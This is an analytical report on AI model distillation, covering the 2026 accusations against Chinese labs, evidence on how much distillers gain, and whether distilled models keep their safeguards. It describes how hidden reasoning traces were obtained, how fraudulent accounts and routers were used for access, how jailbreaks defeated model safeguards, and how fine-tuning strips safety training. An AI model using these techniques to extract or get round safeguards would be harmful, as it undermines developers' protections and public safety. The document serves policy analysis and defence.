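# Restricting AI Model Distillation and API Access: Effects on Security and Commercial Value

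## What distillation is and why developers restrict it

Distillation is training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It has become a subject of security and trade policy because a company can also use it on a competitor's model. In February 2026, three developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) publicly reported that others were distilling their models on a large scale, against their terms of service. Distillation is unauthorized when the teacher's developer forbids it.

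A model's weights are its learned numbers, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The leading US developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests, or prompts, and receive answers. A customer who distills through an API never obtains the weights. Distillation therefore cannot "steal" a model wholesale, as Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, told senators (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). That would require taking the file of weights, which for a leading model probably runs to several terabytes. Distillation yields training data, and the distiller still needs a model to train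 and the chips to train it on.

Many current models also write out their reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is valuable to a distiller because it contains the method as well as the result. Providers therefore often hide it or show only a shortened version, called a reasoning summary.

### From probabilities to text

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), in which three Google researchers tried to make models cheaper to run. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user costs too much. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, the researchers trained one small model to reproduce the averaged predictions.

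An ordinary training label for a photograph contains only the right answer, such as "BMW". A trained classifier produces a probability for every class, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. In the researchers' example, a classifier very rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student model that learns these ratios learns which things resemble each other.

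Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so the method first spreads them out. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.3, 0.7 and 0.005 percent. At $T=5$ they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the wrong answers are now large enough for the student to learn from.

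The student uses the same high temperature while it trains. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a weighted average of two parts:

$$L_{2015} = -(1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \alpha \log q_c^{(1)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $c$ is the correct class. The first part is smallest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The second gets smaller as the student gives the correct class a higher probability at normal temperature. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight $\alpha$ on the second part. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the first part's gradients, which shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$.

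They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

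An API customer usually cannot follow this recipe. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the formula would require the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position. What an API normally returns is the text alone. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out a version for machine translation that needs nothing more. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over whole answers, which means minimizing, for each prompt $x$,

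$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. Nobody can add up that many terms, so Kim and Rush kept one. They ran the teacher on each source sentence, saved the high-probability translation $\hat{y}$ that a search procedure found, and trained the student on it as if it were the reference translation:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log q(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

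$J$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\hat{y}_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$. This is ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and answers, which is what a distiller does with text from an API.

Withholding a model's probabilities does not by itself prevent distillation, because a student can learn from the teacher's text. In Kim and Rush's experiments, students trained on text did better on English-to-German translation than those trained to match the teacher word by word, and about equally well on Thai-to-English. In the German–English experiments, a single answer from the simplest search accounted for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability on average. Kim and Rush also noted that answers can be drawn from the teacher at random, which is close to what an API user does. Averaged over many draws, the loss equals the full sum over all possible answers. However,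 these were small translation systems, and the researchers controlled the teacher. How much a rival gains today from a frontier model's text is a separate and disputed question.

### What developers do with a teacher's output

Modern practice has moved somewhat away from both formulas. Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine it, partly by fine-tuning on very good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and training rewards successful attempts. A stronger model's output can help at each of these stages. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four uses.

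The most familiar target is synthetic data. Public text is finite and the best private datasets are closed, so a developer prompts the teacher for scenarios, tasks and worked answers and trains on those. Reasoning traces are a second target, and a distiller can sometimes get usable ones even where the provider hides the originals. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

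A teacher can also clean data from other sources by removing duplicates, errors and faulty reasoning. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up reasoning traces captured from Claude before training on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days. Finally, a teacher can grade attempts in reinforcement learning, where something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, as CNAS points out, but judging whether a program has kept all its features after being translated into another programming language takes a highly capable model.

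The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described another technique in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The distiller sends the same prompts to the teacher and student and trains a third model, a discriminator, to tell their answers apart. The distiller then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them.

When the teacher is used for cleaning or grading, the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, which makes it hard to say where distillation stops. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A team uses a GPT model to produce data for a small tool that converts PDFs to clean text, runs the tool over a large collection of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Lambert asks whether the final model is distilled from GPT but does not answer.

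### Distillation with permission

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google distills its fast, low-cost Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner. CNAS gives three more examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, which it released as open-weight models. OpenAI offers a tool that lets business customers distill its models into custom versions for their own tasks. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, an open-weight model.

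Olmo also shows how uncertain the boundary is. Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, says they draw on a mix of open and closed teacher models. The terms of closed models generally forbid using the API to build competing language models, but Lambert writes in Interconnects that providers had seldom enforced this before the recent Chinese cases. Toner likewise described academic distillation from company models as common and largely accepted, as long as the researchers are not trying to compete commercially.

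### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI moved first, with a memo to the US House select committee on China on 12 February. It accused DeepSeek, whose R1 model had unsettled markets a year earlier, of trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American developers had built, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways to reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

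On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The prompts instructed Gemini to keep the language of its "thinking content" consistent with the user's, and Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google did not name anyone responsible, and said its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the internal reasoning traces. Toner told the Senate that Chinese firms were behind the activity all three companies reported, but Google attributed the attempts on its models to private companies and researchers around the world.

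Anthropic gave the most detailed account, on 23 February. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for roughly four-fifths of the traffic. In September, Anthropic published further counts that were much larger.

| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic reported in September 2026 |
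|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

These are one company's figures about its own competitors. Anthropic stated high confidence in the February attributions, which it based on internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with corroboration from industry partners, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records. An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot silently passed its own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if its Kimi model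 had written them, and saved at least some for training.

Chinese state media rejected the accusation Anthropic made against Alibaba in June. In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was widely used across the industry. Distillation is widely used, as Anthropic concedes, but that does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

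The accusations continued on 30 September, when OpenAI said Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The US government has taken the companies' side, first in a White House memorandum in April and later in a joint advisory, covered by CyberScoop, from the FBI and two federal security agencies.

### Security and commercial value

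Developers restrict distillation for two reasons that rest on different facts. The commercial reason is to recover costs. Creating a frontier model takes a large team, months of research and, by Toner's figures, tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival that trains on the model's answers can acquire some of the same capability for much less and undercut the original. The developer loses the sale wherever the rival is based, even if the student model is harmless. OpenAI's rule follows this logic. The memo to Congress accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but the company does "not allow our outputs to be used to create imitation frontier AI models", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

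The security concern is who gains a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards remain. Developers use training and filters to stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to retain these safeguards, that foreign laboratories can pass the capabilities on to military and surveillance agencies, and that publishing a distilled model's weights spreads the capabilities beyond any government's control. It also argues that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips by giving laboratories without enough chips another way to catch up.

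A student model may plausibly fail to pick up the original model's safeguards, because it is fine-tuned on the original's answers, and a distiller who asks only for code will collect few refusals for it to copy. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, so the danger depends on whether it does so, and on who uses the model, at least as much as on the copying.

Google gives two examples that separate the commercial concern from the security one. A competitor might copy a model tuned for financial analysis to sell a similar product, which would be a business loss with no obvious security consequence. Someone might also copy a coding model to run it without guardrails, which could be dangerous even if they never sell anything.

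A given measure can therefore serve one aim and do little for the other. A contract clause against competing models protects revenue but adds little security when the rival is a domestic company that would have installed every safeguard. Refusing to sell in China, as Anthropic does for what it describes as national security reasons, gives up revenue. A filter that blocks hazardous requests keeps those answers out of a student model's training data but leaves the rest of the model open to copying. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up after the model's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

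### The dispute over terms

Competing definitions of the practice emphasize these two concerns differently. The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation authorized when it happens within a company or under a permissive license for an open-source model. "Adversarial distillation" often involves covert or indirect access and often breaches the developer's terms, and the Forum's main worry is that it copies capabilities without the safety measures. The Forum's definition does not depend on nationality, whereas CNAS uses the same phrase more narrowly to mean large-scale extraction through unauthorized access to US systems in order to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction.

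A case from the United States shows the difference. In the litigation between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's counsel asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distill one another and, when pressed, answered "Partly." The CNAS definition excludes this case because no foreign adversary is involved. The Forum's definition could include it, although the Forum calls those responsible "malicious actors", a term that fits a domestic competitor poorly. Commercially, this is the kind of conduct OpenAI's terms are meant to prevent.

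Anthropic and Google use the phrase "distillation attack", which Lambert calls a "horrible term" in Interconnects. Some Chinese laboratories do get around API controls to extract information that developers meant to withhold. Lambert wants that stopped but would call it "jailbreaking or abuse", because in his view the fault lies in the false identities and the tricks for exposing reasoning traces. The word "attack" casts suspicion on a standard technique that academics and small companies depend on, and Lambert fears that lawmakers will respond with rules that make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use in the United States.

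Lambert builds models by distillation and so has a stake in what the practice is called, as do the companies that prefer the harsher word. The objection is sound up to a point, because a fake account is fraudulent whatever its owner does with the answers. But Lambert's replacement term doesn't cover every case Anthropic considers illicit. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and put them into its distillation pipeline. Anthropic counts this training as illicit even though buying transcripts requires no jailbreaking.

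## What a rival gains from another model's outputs

Restricting a model's outputs is worthwhile only to the extent that they would make a rival's model better or more dangerous. The rival's gain is the difference between the model it trained on those outputs and the one it would have built without them, using the same chips, staff and time. Nobody can test the second model because it was never built. Researchers rely on controlled experiments and estimates of how much text distillers have collected, while journalists rely on documents and people who know the Chinese companies.

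### Full traces against summaries

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) compared two student models trained on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8, one on full reasoning traces and the other on summaries. Anthropic tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve one, a model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. The student trained on full traces solved 80.4 percent of the problems, and the student trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent.

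The student with full traces solved 402 of the 500 problems and the other solved 359, so the first had about 30 percent fewer failures (98 against 141). The 8.6-point difference is too large to attribute to the choice of problems, since its standard error is about 2.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent. That standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. The same recipe can produce somewhat better or worse students, and only repeated training would measure how much they vary.

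Traces help because they give the student more of the teacher's work to imitate. The final repair to a program may be only a few lines long, but the trace before it includes an interpretation of the error message, possible causes and the reasons for rejecting some of them. A summary keeps the main conclusions but drops most of the steps between them, so the student has to infer how one leads to the next.

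The 8.6 points measure only what full traces add over summaries. Measuring what distillation as a whole adds would require a third score, from the same student before it had seen any of Claude's output. Good open-weight models can already solve many of these problems, so the summaries don't account for all of the 71.8 percent. Still, a rival who gets nothing better than summaries can have a strong coding model. Anthropic also had the exact traces, whereas a rival would usually have to trick the model into revealing them or have it reconstruct them, and the copies could be worse.

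OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which followed on 20 November, made a similar comparison with cybersecurity in mind. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarizes the design. OpenAI fine-tuned students on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some of them exact traces and others high-level summaries, and then applied a light round of reinforcement learning. The students with exact traces did better.

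O'Shei gives no scores, so this shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The result is more informative than one from fine-tuning alone, because reinforcement learning gave the students with summaries a chance to catch up and they did not. However, a light round is a weak test of whether they could, and a company training a flagship model would do far more reinforcement learning. The choice of tasks matters for the security argument because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

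Both companies hide their models' traces and have an interest in showing that the traces are valuable. Academic work from before the current dispute supports them and includes the missing baseline. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Google was still showing Gemini's traces to users then, but soon hid them. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the reason was probably fear of distillation.

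A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen model had presumably learned most of what it needed in pre-training. The traces then taught it to work through a problem at length. If so, a small amount of text helps a student model much more when it already has the underlying knowledge.

An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023), tested the less favorable case by fine-tuning small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks the training data covered poorly. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style without its accuracy. These models were weak by current standards and had only answers to learn from, so the result is limited evidence of what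 a modern company could gain with a strong base model and a supply of reasoning traces. It is still a good reason not to infer much from one company's model sounding like another's.

### How much text the distillers collected

Part of the argument for a large effect is based on volume. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even when the extracted text is divided among the three companies, it is larger than R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

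That overstates it a little. An equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, about one order of magnitude more, but the actual division was very unequal. Lambert's estimate implies roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies that range to each company's traffic, including the larger counts Anthropic published in September.

| Developer and disclosure | Implied tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
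|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI, February | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax, February | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |
| Zhipu, September | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| DeepSeek, September | 113 to 303 billion | 18 to 47 |
| Moonshot AI, September | 216 to 575 billion | 34 to 90 |
| Alibaba, September | 1.4 to 3.8 trillion | 221 to 590 |

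The September rows are rougher than the others, because they assume that exchanges stayed the same length.

DeepSeek's February figure is evidence against the view that distillation explains China's progress. DeepSeek was the best known of the three companies, but its 150,000 exchanges were about 1 percent of the total and probably contained less text than R1's fine-tuning data. If its models were competitive, that was mostly due to its own work or to other teacher models, such as the OpenAI models it had allegedly reached through third-party routers. This argument is weaker now because, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in 14 days of July as in the whole campaign disclosed in February.

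Token counts are a poor guide to how much a rival benefits, because they tend to overstate the amount of training data it gets. A coding agent typically resends the conversation so far with each new request, so an estimate may count the same text many times. Distillers also discard weak answers, and some of Moonshot's traffic consisted of questions from its own customers that it passed on to Claude.

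But a few well-chosen exchanges can also help a rival more than their length suggests, as the thousand Gemini traces did. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for reinforcement learning. A grade may take only a few tokens but still influences what the student learns from a much longer attempt. Anthropic also describes laboratories using Claude to write tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. The student can attempt each task many times without another request to Claude.

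### Where imitation runs out

Training on a teacher's answers rewards the student for reproducing them, so it does little to make the student better than the teacher. Errors also build up, because the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote but in use has to continue its own, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. On a task with hundreds of steps, it can soon reach a situation that has no example in its training data. Reinforcement learning helps with both problems because the model trains on its own attempts.

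DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with training on another model's answers. DeepSeek trained a large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked solutions to imitate, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. DeepSeek then applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller Qwen model, which scored 47 percent. The same Qwen model scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on answers from R1.

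A large model can improve enormously through practice, while a small one may improve much more by copying a strong teacher than by practicing. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond the frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its experiment used its own model as the teacher and mostly concerned problems with answers that are easy to check, so it does not establish how much a company of Alibaba's size, training a very large model, gains from Claude.

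CNAS argues that distillation and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. A student that has first learned from a better model can solve more of the problems it is given during reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones. Developers can use what it learns to help pre-train the next model. A distiller can skip some rounds of this cycle that the teacher's developer had to go through.

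The distiller's supply of chips limits how far this goes, because the student's own attempts use computing power no matter who grades them. The Frontier Model Forum says the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on how much computing power it has. CNAS points out that distillation does save the distiller some computing power, because American servers generate the data. A former Alibaba engineer described a similar attraction to Reuters, saying that one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

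### Whether distillation closed the gap

The engineer's remark comes from a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published on 17 November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

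Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's models to help train other models in several ways. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to make such plans.

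These documents are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but weaker evidence of its effect on China's best models. The three projects used published methods and teacher models that were no longer at the frontier by late 2026, and they aimed at particular skills such as planning or a new language. Companies that harvest Claude's answers through fake accounts are unlikely to publish papers about doing so. Many of the documents may concern ordinary distillation, since Beijing encourages the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The government documents contain no instructions for companies to distill American models.

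Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. According to a US official familiar with talks between American and Chinese regulators in July, Washington believes that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic took a position in February that was closer to the official's but milder, saying that the Chinese laboratories' progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

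CNAS infers from the behavior of Chinese AI companies that they benefit substantially from distillation, though it does not estimate by how much. The companies are skilled and compete in a harsh market, so their continued investment in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not work. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has few counterparts to the American firms that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that Chinese developers get such data elsewhere.

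This is persuasive evidence that distillation is worth its cost to the distillers, but it is not evidence that distillation matters more than everything else they do. A company will pay for a modest improvement if the price is low enough, and a few percentage points on a benchmark may decide which model customers choose. The shortage of domestic data firms has other possible explanations, such as companies preparing their data in-house.

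A better test would be to cut off rivals' supply of model outputs. Something like this began in autumn 2026. On 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defenses had reduced the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI was tightening its own defenses. If distillation was the main reason for China's progress, the next Chinese models should come later or be worse.

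Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

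A US rule that took effect at almost the same time, on 19 November, complicates the test. It restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. According to the same source, Zhipu had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Any later comparison of Chinese models' release dates before and after autumn 2026 will therefore reflect both changes.

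The rule is too recent to explain much of the delay that had already occurred, but there are other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion for the model on which Zhipu built its latest release. Training a model four times as large takes far more computing power, which was scarce in China well before November, and large training runs can also fall behind for technical reasons. The cause given by one anonymous source explains the delay only "partly", so these other factors may also have contributed.

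Zhipu did release a model that month, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the design is an example of the engineering progress that the skeptics have in mind. Distillation could also have contributed, since Zhipu had collected Claude's outputs on a large scale in the summer.

Moonshot's case has the same problem. The company expects the interval between major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing its Kimi K3, according to The Information, as cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A long wait for Kimi K4 would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of restricting distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin,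 2026) offers better evidence. It reports that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Moonshot evidently still valued other companies' outputs, but it lost only the difference between its preferred teacher models and the next best ones, which may be small when several companies sell models of similar ability.

A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and compare the results. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because it requires the developer's base model from before distillation, its private training data and the distilled text, which is scattered across the American companies that served it. The training would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's scale. The result might go out of date quickly, since a teacher model that helps to grade 10,000-token problems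 may be much more or much less useful on 10-million-token problems.

CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but the pattern would also appear if companies with limited resources concentrated on skills that customers pay for. Comparing the finished models therefore does not show how much distillation contributed.

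CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments as a partial substitute. It cites limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks. The company experiments on traces and summaries are also small controlled experiments. Together with the academic work, they make it hard to argue that outputs are of little use to a rival, particularly for coding and mathematics. They do not support the US official's stronger claim that distillation is the "main reason", because nobody has measured how much other factors contribute.

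### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

Another security argument is that the student model may not copy the original's safeguards. In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" them, so dangerous capabilities can spread with many protections "stripped out entirely". In October, it wrote that companies had in practice released such models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. The evidence is much better for the October claim, which concerns what the student's developer did before release, than for the February claim, which attributes the loss of safeguards to the copying itself.

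A rival cannot copy all of a commercial model's safeguards through distillation. Providers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they may also run filters on their servers that block dangerous requests or answers. These filters are separate programs, so a student model cannot acquire them by training on the commercial model's answers. Any developer that wants filters has to build its own, whether or not it distilled its model.

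Refusals are different because they appear in the text. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution along with its style, and that their output became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT training data increased. Distillation can therefore pass on safe behavior, but whether it does depends on what the distiller asks and which answers it keeps. Someone who wants a coding model, for example, has good reason to delete the few refusals they receive.

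Distillers can also use another model's outputs to train in the restrictions they want, which may differ from those of the original developer. Anthropic observed DeepSeek asking Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

Distillation could literally remove safeguards in one case, when the student model already has them from earlier training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Claude's harmless coding answers might have a similar effect. But the harm comes from fine-tuning in general, whichever model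 supplies the answers, and a developer can test for it and repeat the safety training before release.

Tests of Chinese models have found weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

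The evidence on Zhipu is more recent and includes Anthropic's account of how the company looked for a model it could extract hacking skills from. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and, according to Fasano and colleagues, judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

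Zhipu fairly clearly released a dangerous model with little protection, but it is less clear that distillation contributed to the lack of protection. GLM-5.3 had some safeguards, which simple techniques defeated, so Zhipu at least had the opportunity to strengthen them. Its alleged search for a teacher model from which it could extract hacking skills suggests that it wanted those skills and gave less attention to controlling them. A company with the same priorities could have used reinforcement learning instead to train those skills and released an equally unprotected model.

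The comparison with Claude also mixes the effects of distillation with those of publishing the weights. Anthropic can keep its filters running because Claude stays on servers that it or its partners control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter and train its refusals away. Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A developer that copied all of Claude's refusals would therefore still have trouble making them last in a model whose weights it published.

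A researcher could isolate the effect of distillation by training several students from one open-weight model with known safeguards. Some would train on a teacher's answers with the refusals included, some on the same answers with the refusals removed, and some on human-written answers with similar content. If the first group became as compliant as the others, distillation itself would be the cause. The evaluations by CAISI and Anthropic tested finished products, so they cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of the developer's other choices.

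If a rival developer did not add proper safeguards to its models, blocking distillation may delay its next dangerous model or make it less capable, but that model will still lack proper safeguards. Persuading or requiring the developer to add them would address the problem directly, and would also cover models built without distillation.

A student model's safeguards hardly matter to some users. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic defense systems. CNAS mentions a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese military that has worked with a local firm on a system running on DeepSeek. Institutions like these train or adapt models for their own purposes and would have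 no reason to keep refusals that got in the way. The papers and patents can show that the researchers used American outputs, but not how well the resulting systems work or how much worse they would have been with a Chinese teacher model.

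## Limits on who can use a model

A rival needs an account, its own or someone else's, to collect these outputs. Developers restrict access by refusing service in certain countries, excluding companies with certain owners, checking identity documents, capping usage and reserving some models for selected customers. These measures work only if developers know who their customers are, but many requests reach them through other companies.

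### Countries and owners

A provider enforces a regional ban by publishing a list of supported countries and refusing customers everywhere else. China and Russia are missing from Anthropic's list. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The provider has to infer a person's location from evidence such as the internet address of a request. The policy researchers Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, recommend that companies also look for patterns in payment methods and in how customers create accounts.

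The ban excludes everyone in China, from a student who wants help with an essay to an engineer at MiniMax. It also leaves the local market to Chinese companies. According to Free Malaysia Today, the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba. Anthropic now accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has identified.

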